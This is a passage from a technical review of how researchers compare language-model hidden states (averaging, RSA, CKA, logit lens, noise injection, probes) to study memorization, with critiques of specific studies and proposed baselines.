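Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, compare exam questions in English with the same questions in five other languages. For each prompt, they average the hidden states of all its tokens at a given layer, which gives one vector whatever the prompt's length. They then take the cosine similarity between the vectors for the English question and its translation. They argue for averaging because languages split into tokens differently. An English question may have 20 tokens and its Hindi translation 45, with no obvious way to pair them up. Comparing them token by token would require an alignment, and errors in the alignment would add noise.

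Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides differences at individual tokens. This is a serious limitation for research on memorization, because a model predicts "Mary" from the state at a single position. In a 50-token prompt, under the same simplified assumptions as before, replacing one token's state with a perpendicular one lowers the similarity of the averages only from 1 to 0.98. A model could therefore retrieve the fact in one prompt but not in the other, and the score would hardly change.

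Massive activations make this worse. Suppose two ten-token prompts each contain one token with a value of 2,622 in the same dimension. Each prompt's average then has a value of about 262 there. If the rest of each average has a length of 30, and these two remainders are perpendicular, the averages still have a similarity of 0.99. Leaving out the starting token is a simple precaution, but in some models full stops and words such as "and" and "of" also have massive activations.

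Tamo and colleagues report similarities of 0.95 to 0.99 for most languages in the middle layers of their models. Shared meaning could produce such scores, but so could anisotropy or the format that all the exam questions share. The main analysis doesn't compare an English question with a different question in Spanish, which would be the obvious check. The scores do fall in the last layers, to 0.36 for English and Arabic in the model Bloom, so the measure can detect a difference. But the score for unrelated text varies by layer, so that fall is little evidence of how unrelated questions would score in the middle layers.

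Length can distort averages too. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, compared solutions to the same problems in 11 programming languages and measured how similar each language's solutions were to English descriptions of the problems. Solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation between similarity to English and code length had a magnitude of 0.96, so length alone almost determined which programming language looked closest to English. In StarEncoder, a smaller model of a different design, the correlation never exceeded 0.23. Diera and colleagues therefore used only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. They also centred the states, because random pairs of solutions in CodeLlama had average similarities from 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the layer.

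### Comparing sets of states

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relationships within two sets of states. For example, the words "lion", "tiger" and "spoon" might each have one state from a dictionary-style prompt and another from an ordinary sentence. RSA first computes the cosine similarity between each pair of words in the dictionary-style prompts, which might give 0.8 for lion and tiger, 0.1 for lion and spoon, and 0.2 for tiger and spoon. It then does the same for the ordinary sentences, which might give 0.5, 0.0 and 0.1, and correlates the two lists of scores. Here the correlation is 0.998, because the pairs follow almost the same pattern even though the second list is lower throughout.

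The two sets don't need the same number of dimensions, so RSA can compare hidden states with other kinds of data. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare eight models' hidden states for 5,000 nouns with the models' own choices of related words. In each trial, a model saw one noun and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. The centred hidden states had an average correlation of 0.43 with these choices. For comparison, their correlations were 0.20 with FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, and 0.74 with the average of the other seven models.

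The layer that best matched the model's choices depended on how the word's hidden states were obtained. When a prompt focused on the word, for example by asking for its meaning, the best match came about 30% of the way through the layers. When the word's states were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, it came at about 72%. A finding that word meaning resides in a particular part of a model may therefore partly reflect the prompt used.

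RSA can also compare one model with itself in different contexts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA3-70B reads example pairs of descriptions and words, then has to supply the word for a new description. The RSA correlation with the states formed after 120 examples was 0.800 for states formed after one example and 0.970 for those formed after 24. The relationships between concepts are therefore very similar after 24 and 120 examples, but the vectors themselves may differ. If changing the context moved every vector into dimensions that are empty in the other context, and preserved the angles between the vectors, RSA would still give 1, although the two vectors for each concept would be perpendicular. A later layer that could use one set of vectors might be unable to use the other.

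Broad groups can also inflate the correlation. If half the items are people and half are diseases, both lists will probably have higher scores within each half than between them. The lists could then correlate strongly even if the people were arranged completely differently in the two sets. *Readable, Faithful, Used* avoids this by computing the correlation within each group. Another solution is to compare the correlation with a null, computed by repeatedly shuffling the items of one set only within their groups and recalculating the correlation each time.

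Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works in a similar way but uses dot products, the top line of the cosine formula. In its simplest form, the researcher first subtracts from every state the mean of its own set. The next step is to compute the dot product of every pair of items, including each item with itself. This gives one table, *K*, for the first set and another, *L*, for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treating each as one long vector:

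$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Dot products grow with vector length, so a few very long vectors can determine the result. If both sets include a starting token with massive activations, CKA can be close to 1 regardless of how similar the other tokens' hidden states are.

CKA also gives high scores when there are few items and many dimensions, even if the two sets are unrelated. Two unrelated sets of 100 random vectors, each with 4,096 dimensions, would score about 0.98. Random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large values for each item's similarity to itself and small values elsewhere. With 1,000 vectors in each set, the score would still be about 0.80. RSA and a debiased version of CKA avoid this problem by leaving out each item's similarity to itself.

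Both methods need the two sets to contain the same items, or items matched one to one. They can compare passages with their paraphrases, or one list of names in two kinds of prompt, but they can't directly compare idioms a model has memorized with a different list of idioms it hasn't.

### Baselines for "more similar"

A similarity score needs other scores beside it. Suppose a researcher claims that a model represents Tom Cruise's mother in the same way in "He wrote to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Reporters met Mary Lee Pfeiffer", based on the state at "Pfeiffer" in each. At least three baselines are relevant:

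| Baseline | Pair of states | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair | "Pfeiffer" in "He wrote to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "harbour" in "They sailed slowly out of the harbour" | Anisotropy |
| Same-template pair | The last tokens of "He wrote to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "He wrote to Sarah Jane Wilson" | Shared wording and format |
| Same-token pair | "Pfeiffer" in "He wrote to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and in "Reporters met Michelle Pfeiffer" | The shared embedding |

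The baseline states should come from the same layer as the states being compared, with the same correction and at similar positions. Their roles should match too. If the claim compares the predicting state for a name in an answer with the reading state for that name in a question, each baseline should also pair a predicting state with a reading state.

Unrelated pairs are the most common baseline and the easiest to beat. Ethayarajh's results show that states for the same word tend to be more alike than random ones, whether or not the word refers to the same thing. A comparison with the actress Michelle Pfeiffer is therefore a much harder test, because she shares Mary Lee Pfeiffer's surname. If the two mentions of Mary Lee are no more similar than a mention of her and a mention of the actress, the score is evidence only that the states encode the surname. The model might still have a concept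 of the person that occupies a few directions among thousands and has little effect on the overall cosine.

Comparisons between memorized and non-memorized groups need a separate baseline for each group. If the memorized group is mostly code, as it is for Pythia, its baseline can be the similarity between hidden states for code that the model has not memorized.

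## How do hidden states differ between memorized and non-memorized outputs?

When a model reproduces memorized text, it usually starts to favour the right token well before its last layer and finishes with high confidence in it. Researchers have also found differences between memorized and non-memorized text in the last layer's hidden states, and in how well internal states recover from noise added at the first layer. The main difficulty in interpreting these results is separating the effects of memorization from those of confidence.

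### Following a prediction through the layers

A model computes its output probabilities only from the last layer's hidden state, but a researcher can apply the same final step to a state from any earlier layer. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would have made if it had skipped the remaining layers:

$$p^l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^l)$$

Here *h<sup>l</sup>* is the predicting state at layer *l* and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the unembedding matrix. The researcher can then look up any token's probability at that layer and its rank among all tokens in the vocabulary.

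Haviv and colleagues used the logit lens on idioms in two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT. They tracked the rank and probability, from the first layer to the last, of the token that the model eventually predicted. For a non-memorized idiom, this token is a wrong word. For example, if a model completed "crying over spilt" with "blood" instead of "milk", they tracked "blood". They then averaged the ranks and probabilities separately for memorized and non-memorized idioms.

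When a model completes a memorized idiom, its prediction forms in two phases across the layers. In the first, which Haviv and colleagues call candidate promotion, the predicted token rises from a rank in the thousands to the top few while its probability stays close to zero. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, this phase lasts until layer 20, where the probability is still below 0.1. In the second phase, confidence boosting, the probability rises steeply and ends above 0.6 in all four models. For idioms the models failed to complete and for Wikipedia snippets, the probability ends at about 0.2, and the two phases are weaker and often hard to tell apart.

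Memorized tokens also start lower in the ranking, with an average rank of about 6,000 in the first layers of GPT-2 medium, compared with 3,000 for the other groups. The rarity of idioms' last words seems to explain little of this, since the correlation between a token's starting rank and its frequency was only −0.22. Haviv and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to local patterns such as common word pairs, which help with ordinary text but not with an idiom whose ending depends on the whole prompt. They selected their idioms for that property, so other memorized text, such as a software licence full of common word pairs, may not start as low.

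The researchers then gave GPT-2 medium 17,855 factual statements to complete, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is". It got 786 right. The probability of the correct answers went through the same two phases, climbing quickly from layer 16, but then fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attributed this drop to prompts with several reasonable endings. They checked 100 of the prompts by hand and found that for 82, the model's top five predictions included more than one correct continuation.

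This drop helps separate memory from confidence. The correct facts end with about the same probability as the idioms that the model failed to complete, but they reach it by a very different path through the layers. The two phases therefore can't be just a by-product of high confidence in the final layer.

The idiom result is weaker evidence, because the gap between 0.6 and 0.2 is partly due to the choice of text. An idiom has one acceptable ending, while a Wikipedia snippet usually has many, so a model that has memorized an idiom can put most of its probability on that ending. A curve that rises to 0.6 is also steeper than one that rises to 0.2, even if the two have the same shape. A better comparison group would be text that a model can predict confidently without having memorized it, such as the invented list "red, cup, seven, red, cup", where the next word is "seven". If the prediction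 of "seven" went through the same two phases, they would be a feature of confident prediction in general.

Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to six families of models, comparing sequences with memorization scores of 1 and 0. In both groups, token probabilities rose slowly in the early layers and then jumped in the later ones, so they concluded that the jump is mainly a general mechanism for producing output. Memorized tokens had clearly higher probabilities in the later layers, often by more than 0.5, and became highly predictable well before the last layer. Memorized text in these models therefore differs from non-memorized text more in how high the probabilities get than in whether they rise late.

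### Do early layers retrieve the memory?

Haviv and colleagues conclude that models retrieve memorized text in their early layers, because the right token reaches the top of the ranking there. But the logit lens can detect a token only if the hidden state is already in a form that the output step can use. An early layer might retrieve the idiom in some other form, which a later layer converts into a prediction of "milk". Until then, the lens would give "milk" a low rank even though the model had already retrieved the idiom. The layer where a token reaches the top is therefore the latest point at which retrieval could have happened.

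They also tested the early layers directly, by removing parts of the feed-forward blocks. A block's output is a weighted sum of several thousand vectors,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where the weight *m<sub>j</sub>* depends on the text and the vector *v<sub>j</sub>* is fixed after training. Setting a weight to zero removes that vector's contribution. The researchers took 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorized and intervened in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. In one version they removed the ten largest contributions in each layer, and in the other they removed everything except those ten.

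Keeping only the ten largest contributions in the first layer changed the predicted word for every idiom. The share of idioms whose predicted word changed fell steeply over the first ten layers and then more gradually. In the upper layers, the intervention rarely changed the word and mostly made the model less confident. Removing the ten largest contributions had a strong effect only in the first layer.

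This is consistent with early retrieval, but the experiment included only memorized idioms. Removing almost all of the first feed-forward block's output would probably disrupt any prediction, because every later layer builds on it. Running the same test on Wikipedia snippets would show how much of the pattern is specific to memorized text.

### Differences in the last layer

Li and colleagues compare the hidden states behind correct and incorrect answers across five models and six datasets. They plot each answer as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Points for correct and incorrect answers overlap a little but are mostly separate, except for idioms, where the difference is harder to see. The points for the three sets of factual questions cluster more tightly than those for proper nouns and disease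 names.

Some difference in the last layer is inevitable, because if the model is more confident about one group of answers, the last hidden states for that group must be different too. Li and colleagues' own figures show that the confidence does differ. These are the average probabilities that LLaMA-2 13B gave to the tokens it generated:

| Dataset | Memorized | Non-memorized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
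| Proper nouns | 0.7381 | 0.3780 | 0.36 |
| Occupations, birthplaces and similar facts | 0.8362 | 0.5386 | 0.30 |
| Disease names | 0.7646 | 0.5489 | 0.22 |
| Facts about places | 0.6789 | 0.4759 | 0.20 |
| Celebrities and their parents | 0.8371 | 0.6787 | 0.16 |
| Idioms | 0.4254 | 0.3279 | 0.10 |

Idioms have both the smallest difference in probability and the least visible separation in the plots. Li and colleagues suspect that the two have the same cause. If so, the plots may largely show how confident the model was. The researchers also split their samples at random and found no real difference in probability between the halves. The gap between right and wrong answers is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from a systematic difference other than memorization.

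The number of tokens in each answer could also affect how widely each group's points spread, because Li and colleagues average over an answer's tokens and averages of more vectors vary less. If each token's state has variance σ² and any two states in an answer have correlation ρ, the variance of an average over *n* tokens is

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Suppose hidden states are averaged over each answer's tokens, and answers have five tokens in one group and three in the other. If the states within an answer are uncorrelated, the variance of the first group's averages would be 60% of the second's. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 90%. Token counts alone could therefore change the spread a lot or a little, depending on how similar the states within an answer are. Researchers could avoid the problem by using only the state that predicts each answer's first token.

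For the celebrity data, the separation in the plots may also reflect the type of question. LLaMA-3 8B answered about five times as many parent questions correctly as child questions. If the plots combine both types, 84% of the memorized points come from questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", while 59% of the non-memorized points come from questions like "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer". PCA would pick up a strong difference between the two types even if it were unrelated to memorization. The same could happen with occupations and birthplaces if the model does better on one of them. A more informative plot would include only one type of question and compare right and wrong answers that the model gave with similar confidence.

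### States for partly memorized text

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared sequences that Pythia models had memorized to different degrees, including partly memorized ones. They collected the last-layer hidden state of each generated token, grouped the sequences by memorization score, and computed the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between groups. They also plotted the states using PCA.

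Sequences with high scores clustered together, including some that the model reproduced imperfectly. Fully memorized sequences and those with slightly lower scores had cosine similarities above 0.9. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of "paraphrased memorization", where the model generates text close to the training text in wording and meaning but not identical to it.

The evidence for paraphrased memorization is thin. The term means that a model's output resembles the text that followed the prompt in the training data. But the similar hidden states come from different sequences, such as a fully memorized software licence and a nearly memorized news report, which are not paraphrases of each other. A direct test would compare the hidden states for the model's continuation with those for the real continuation of the same prompt.

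The clustering could also have a simpler explanation. The same study found that when a model gets half of a continuation right, the correct tokens are mostly in the first half, so a sequence with a fairly high score probably starts with a run of correct tokens. At the second or ninth generated token, the model may be reciting such a sequence as accurately as a fully memorized one, with the mistakes coming later. The similarity of 0.9 also needs a baseline, since even random pairs of tokens average 0.89 in GPT-2's last layer.

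Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about how the hidden states change during generation. They first report that cosine similarity stays fairly stable from token to token while Euclidean distance falls, but then conclude that the angle between the vectors "remains stable while the cosine similarity decreases". This is impossible because cosine similarity depends only on the angle. They probably meant that the distance decreases, as they also report in their appendix.

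With that correction, the result still doesn't mean that the sequences become more alike. For two vectors of the same length *L* with an angle θ between them, the distance is

$$d = L\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

If two hidden states each shrink from a length of 100 to 80 while their cosine similarity stays at 0.9, the Euclidean distance between them falls from 44.7 to 35.8. So if the distance falls while the cosine stays stable, this may only mean that hidden states get shorter as the model generates more tokens.

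Distances also grow with model size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to larger hidden states. Pythia 70M uses 512 dimensions and Pythia 1B uses 2,048. If the values in each dimension were of similar size in both models, this difference alone would double the distances. They also suggest that larger models separate different sentences better, and that this helps explain their superior performance. The fall in cosine similarity with model size is better evidence for this than the growth in distances, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

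One study measured a model's confidence using the entropy of its output probabilities, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it widely. Averaged over 10,000 sequences, entropy dropped when the model began generating a memorized continuation and jumped when it began an unmemorized one. But entropy was already lower for memorized sequences while the model was still reading the prompt. Some of this earlier difference could be because the model had memorized the prompt as well, and some because memorized sequences are often code or boilerplate, which is predictable anyway.

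### The intrinsic dimension of memorized text

A text's hidden states may have hundreds of dimensions but vary in only a few independent ways, just as a single number can locate any point along a curved wire. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is an estimate of how many numbers are needed to locate a point in it. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested whether texts with a lower intrinsic dimension are easier to memorize.

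Arnold treats each token's state as a point and uses a method called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, then for evenly spread points in *d* dimensions

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 1.41 times as far away as its nearest in two dimensions, but only about 1.08 times as far in nine, because points in a high-dimensional space have many neighbours at nearly the same distance. The method finds the dimension *d* that best fits the observed ratios. The estimate was 2.08 for part of a website's privacy policy and 9.07 for a description of hippos, crocodiles and a lakeside town.

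Arnold then checked which 150-token sequences four GPT-Neo models had memorized, grouping the sequences by how many exact copies the training data contained. With fewer than ten copies, all four models memorized low-dimensional texts more often than high-dimensional ones. With 10 to 100 copies, the larger models showed a weaker version of this pattern, while the small ones memorized high-dimensional texts slightly more often. With 100 or more copies, dimension made almost no difference.

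However, the hidden states in this study come from BERT, not from the GPT-Neo models that memorized the text. The results therefore concern which kinds of text are easy to memorize, and they don't show whether GPT-Neo's own states have a lower dimension during recitation. The link between the dimension of BERT's states and how easily a text is memorized is also uncertain, because, as Arnold notes, the study controls only for exact copies. A privacy policy has many near-copies on other websites, so one that appears three times word for word might appear thousands of times with a different company's name. Near-copies would matter most when exact copies are few, which is where the effect was strongest.

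### Adding noise to the first layer

In their 2026 study, Chen and colleagues also disturbed the models' hidden states to see whether memorized text depends on more sensitive processing. They added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (\alpha r)^2 I\big)$$

Here, *r* is the typical size of the values in the layer's output, measured as their root mean square, and α sets the strength of the noise. If *r* is 2 and α is 0.5, each value changes by a random amount that is typically around 1. Chen and colleagues used α from 0.1 to 0.5. For a state of average length, the cosine similarity between the noisy and original versions would be about 0.995 when α is 0.1 and 0.89 when α is 0.5.

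They then ran the rest of the model as normal and compared the output of its attention heads, layer by layer, with a run without noise. In every model family, the similarity fell in the early layers and rose again later, so the models seem to remove some of the noise. The similarity recovered less for memorized sequences than for unmemorized ones. The feed-forward blocks showed the same general pattern, except that in the early layers memorized sequences were closer to their noise-free versions than unmemorized sequences were. Only in later layers did they become less similar than unmemorized sequences.

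Chen and colleagues infer that memorized sequences rely on more sensitive pathways and that the models contain specific components for memorization. The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because noise in every dimension at the first layer affects every later layer. A process spread across the whole network could be just as sensitive to this noise as one that depends on a few attention heads. Their experiments removing individual heads are more relevant to whether such components exist.

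Memorized text might be more fragile simply because there is less room for error. Suppose noise makes the model's representation of "spilt" a little more like "spoiled". This would hardly affect a model continuing an ordinary news story, since many continuations would do. But a model completing "crying over spilt milk" needs the exact word to identify the idiom, so its later states might change considerably, even if it processed both texts with the same components.

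The comparison also lacks a separate baseline for each group. Suppose noisy and noise-free runs end with a similarity of 0.80 for unmemorized sequences and 0.65 for memorized ones. If the baseline, the similarity between two unrelated sequences, is 0.60 for the unmemorized group and 0.30 for the memorized group, both groups have recovered half the distance from their baseline to 1. Memorized sequences would look less robust only because their states are more distinctive.

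Text type is a less likely explanation, at least for Pythia. Code and other structural text made up 74.4% of the sequences that Pythia 12B still reproduced exactly at the lowest noise strength and 91.1% at the highest. In OLMo1 7B, the share rose from 51.3% to 91.3%. Noise therefore seems to disrupt recitation of code less than recitation of prose in these models. Pythia's memorized group is mostly code, which should make it more robust, yet it recovered less. In OLMo3 32B, the mix of text barely changed with noise.

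Chen and colleagues combine the noise and logit-lens results into a two-stage hypothesis, in which early layers determine which text to reproduce and later layers turn it into output probabilities. This resembles Haviv and colleagues' account. But Chen and colleagues added noise only at the first layer, so their experiment can't show that early layers matter more than late ones. Adding noise of the same relative strength at layer 5, 15 or 25, in separate runs, would be a fairer test.

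Comparisons between model families also need care because the amount of noise differed in absolute terms. StarCoder's memorized output was the most easily disrupted, which the main text attributes to its training only on code. An appendix gives another possible explanation based on the size of first-layer values. These are unusually large in StarCoder and Pythia, so both received more noise, while OpenLLaMA has the smallest values and was the most robust. Later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and if StarCoder's outputs are not proportionally larger, they will do less to outweigh the noise.

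### Memorized points in an empty space

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, September 2026) suggests another way that memorized text could be fragile without any dedicated components. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained very small transformers on invented grammars. One grammar had 250 tokens in five categories of 50, including M, N, P and Q. An M token was always followed by an N token, and a P token by a Q token.

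During training, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the M tokens to create an artificial token at the category's centre. They did the same for P, then tested points along the line between the two centres. In a model with four layers and 128 dimensions, the expected pattern had formed by iteration 300. The model predicted N at M's centre and switched to Q as the artificial token moved towards P, so it had learned something about the space between its real tokens as well as the tokens themselves.

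By iteration 76,000 the pattern had weakened, and later it disappeared. The model still gave N a high probability after real M tokens, but very little even at the centre of M. Wang and colleagues conclude that as memorization takes over, training adjusts the model only around the points it has seen, and the regions between them become meaningless.

If something similar happens to memorized passages in large models, a little noise would push a hidden state from a familiar point into a region where the model's behaviour is unreliable. Memorized sequences would then recover less, as Chen and colleagues found. This link is speculative because the study of this model looked at input embeddings rather than hidden states in context, and trained the model for 500,000 iterations on 8,000 five-token sequences. Large language models are trained on most of their text far fewer times.

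A second experiment is more useful because it gives a way to separate memory from confidence. Wang and colleagues used a grammar with 60 tokens in six categories of ten, which allows exactly two million six-token sentences. They measured how many bits a model needs to encode a sentence. The model needs fewer bits when it gives the sentence a higher probability. A model that guesses every token at random needs 6 × log<sub>2</sub> 60, or 35.44 bits. A model that knows the grammar perfectly but has not memorized any particular sentences needs log<sub>2</sub> 2,000,000, or 20.93 bits.

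General knowledge alone cannot bring the average below 20.93 bits, so a model that averages fewer bits on its training sentences must have memorized something about them. All three models tested at first improved equally on training sentences and new ones. The smallest then stayed close to 20.93 bits on both, while the largest, with four layers and 64 dimensions, fell well below that on training sentences and got much worse on new ones.

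When text is generated from an invented grammar, researchers can calculate the highest confidence a model could reach without memorizing it. Nobody knows this limit for idioms or web text. Researchers could therefore use an invented grammar to compare hidden states for the same sentences before and after the model's confidence exceeds the limit. This would keep the wording, length and type of text the same and change only how much the model has memorized.

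## Can a probe detect memorization in passages it was not trained on?

Average differences between groups can't show whether a model has memorized a particular passage. A probe might, if memorized passages share a feature in the model's hidden representations that the probe can learn from some passages and detect in others. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report that probes can do this in three language models. But an untrained network produces part of the same result, and one of their probes failed to detect a secret that they had made a model memorize.

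### Why one passage is not enough

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state *h* into a probability:

$$P(\text{memorized} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the direction *w* and the constant *b* until the probability is high for memorized examples and low for the others. Suppose the memorized passage is the start of the MIT software licence, "Permission is hereby granted", and the control is a reworded version that the model has not memorized. Many directions will separate the two, because they contain different words and hidden states carry a lot of information about words. Rupa and Andy found that a probe trained on one such pair reached an accuracy of 1.000 in every model they tested. A probe trained to separate two passages that were both absent from the model's training data would probably do just as well.

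Using more passages doesn't solve the problem if the same ones appear in the probe's training and test data. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes the same difficulty with probes for linguistic properties of words. A probe can memorize the labels of words in its training data and reproduce them when it identifies the same words again, without finding anything in the hidden state that corresponds to the property. Testing on new words would be fairer, although words missing from the probe's training data tend to be rare. The equivalent for passages is to test the probe on whole passages kept out of its training data.

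### Holding out a whole passage

Rupa and Andy began with well-known texts such as software licences, a Creative Commons notice and the filler text "Lorem ipsum". For Pythia-70M, they counted a text as memorized if its average log-probability per token was above −2, meaning a typical token had a probability of at least 0.14. They gave each text a control, a paraphrase in a similar style to which the model assigns a much lower probability, and then wrote a second paraphrase. To add variation, they put 24 neutral openings in front of every text. They recorded the hidden state at the text's last token after each layer.

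They then set aside one memorized text and its control, trained a probe on all the others, and tested it on the 24 versions of each held-out text. They repeated this for every pair and averaged the accuracy.

Some of this accuracy could come from stylistic patterns in the paraphrases. Rupa and Andy therefore repeated the procedure with the first set of paraphrases against the second. The model had memorized neither, so this null measures how well a probe can tell two sets of similar texts apart for other reasons. The gap at layer *d* is the difference between the two accuracies:

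$$g_d = A_d(\text{memorized vs. paraphrase}) - A_d(\text{paraphrase vs. second paraphrase})$$

In the last layer of Pythia-70M, the accuracies were 0.992 and 0.455, which gives a gap of 0.537. These are the results for the three models:

| Model | Memorized texts | Mean gap across layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (layer 6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 (layer 21) |
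| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 (layer 11) |

The paraphrase null is a better baseline for accuracy than 0.5. It reached about 0.8 in the middle layers of Mistral-7B, and all of the excess over 0.5 would otherwise have looked like memorization.

The study uses very few texts, and the 24 versions of each add little independent evidence. When Rupa and Andy resampled the neutral openings for GPT-2 Medium, the mean gap stayed between 0.184 and 0.203. When they dropped one text at a time, the held-out gaps ranged from 0.095 to 0.250. For some tests on Pythia-70M, they left out one of the eight texts, the standard first line of a Python script. This lowered the gap in the last layer from 0.537 to 0.241 and moved the largest gap from layer 6 to layer 4, but the mean hardly changed, at 0.323. The study therefore gives better evidence that a gap exists than of which layer has the largest gap.

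They also ran a larger test using the Pile, the public dataset on which Pythia was trained. They took 4,000 documents and measured how often the model's top prediction matched the next token, given the real text before it. The 30 documents with the highest scores, averaging 98.0%, became the memorized group. The controls came from the lowest-scoring documents in the same parts of the Pile and averaged 35.3%. The gap peaked at 0.413 in layer 3, where the probe's accuracy was 0.965. Dropping any one of the 30 passages left the gap between 0.362 and 0.459.

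This test avoids handwritten paraphrases and uses a larger sample. Both groups come from the training data, so it compares text the model can reproduce with text it can't, rather than seen text with unseen text. But 28 of the 30 memorized passages are from GitHub. Choosing documents by correct predictions also favours repetitive code that a model could guess without having memorized it, and matching the groups by source doesn't remove that bias.

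### What is the probe picking up?

Rupa and Andy measured a mean gap of +0.188 in a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, compared with +0.323 in the trained model on the same seven texts. Nearly three fifths of the average effect is therefore present before any training, when the network can't have memorized anything.

This is possible because random layers still pass on information about the words in the text. For example, the original MIT licence grants permission, while its first paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied" and its second "Authorization is hereby withheld". If the other paraphrases are similar, a probe could use that information to learn to tell refusals from ordinary text. The paraphrase null would not detect this because both of its groups consist of refusals.

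The untrained network's gap peaks at 0.327 in the first layer and falls to −0.042 in the last, where the trained model still has a gap of 0.241. Rupa and Andy therefore rely on the deeper layers. This is sensible, although a trained model may also represent refusals, or anything else that separates the groups, better than an untrained one.

Two other controls give mixed evidence on whether the probe detects more than vocabulary. In GPT-2 Medium, the probe at layer 21 labelled only 14.9% of a set of unmemorized legal passages as memorized, compared with 93.9% for a probe on the embeddings, so by that depth the probe detects more than legal language. But in Pythia-70M, accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.73 when the memorized and control continuations had the same opening and a similar mix of tokens, so vocabulary probably accounts for much of the higher accuracy in the main test.

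None of these controls accounts for predictability. The model assigns high probability to all the memorized texts and low probability to both sets of paraphrases, so the null can't remove the difference in confidence. The model also uses the state at a text's last token to predict the next token, so a probe might detect the model's confidence rather than memorization.

A probe can also wrongly classify familiar phrases as memorized. The probe in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) did this with phrases such as "Click here to...", even though the model predicted the tokens badly. A revised probe lowered the average score for misclassified tokens from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average for correctly identified tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82.

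As a harder test, Rupa and Andy planted a secret in Pythia-70M by fine-tuning the model until it gave the secret's tokens an average probability of over 99%. A probe trained on the naturally memorized texts scored 0.500 on this secret, which is chance, at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. They then planted five secrets and tested whether a probe trained on some of them could recognize another. Its accuracy on memorized secrets reached only 0.514, while the null reached 0.683.

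Rupa and Andy conclude that memorization from pretraining and from rapid fine-tuning leaves different traces in a model of this size. That may be right, but it also means the probe is not a general detector of memorization. It may be detecting a narrower property the licences and notices share, such as being standard text that appears all over the web.

### Removing the direction that the probe reads

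Even a probe that identified memorized text perfectly might be using information that the model doesn't need for recitation. To test this, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the hidden states in layer 4 of Pythia-70M. If *ŵ* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, the new state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

For example, if *ŵ* is (1, 0, 0), the state (5, 2, 3) becomes (0, 2, 3). The layers above then process the altered state as usual.

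The gap in layer 4 fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the model kept reciting the memorized texts. Their average log-probability fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats (natural-log units) per token. A fall of 0.116 would reduce a token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.45. The log-probability of ordinary text fell by 0.025 nats per token, so the intervention affected memorized text slightly more.

At least 0.143 of the original 0.643 gap came from the paraphrase null falling below chance (0.5), not from the probe recognizing memorized text. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the null's accuracy must have been 0.357 or lower. With only seven texts, a null this far below chance could easily be noise. If a probe guessed at random and got either all versions of a text right or all of them wrong, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.19.

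The experiment shows that recitation doesn't depend on this particular direction at this layer, but the model may still use the information the probe found, since other directions may also carry it. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal after the removal, and in a related experiment Rupa and Andy had to remove four directions to bring the probe close to chance. Still, a high probe score is not enough to identify the mechanism that produces memorized text.

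Conversely, a probe can still work after a model stops reciting the text. Rupa and Andy trained a small model to complete nine prefixes with fixed secrets, then trained it to imitate a second model that had seen the same prefixes with a new random continuation each time. The first model's recall fell from 0.98 to almost zero, but a probe could still recognize held-out prefixes with up to 0.922 accuracy, compared with 0.661 in the second model.

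This result also suggests that the probe measures more than confidence. After the imitation training, the first model no longer predicted the secrets with high confidence, yet its hidden states still differed between prefixes that had once had fixed endings and those that had not. This evidence is limited because the model had only four layers and a vocabulary of 43 characters.

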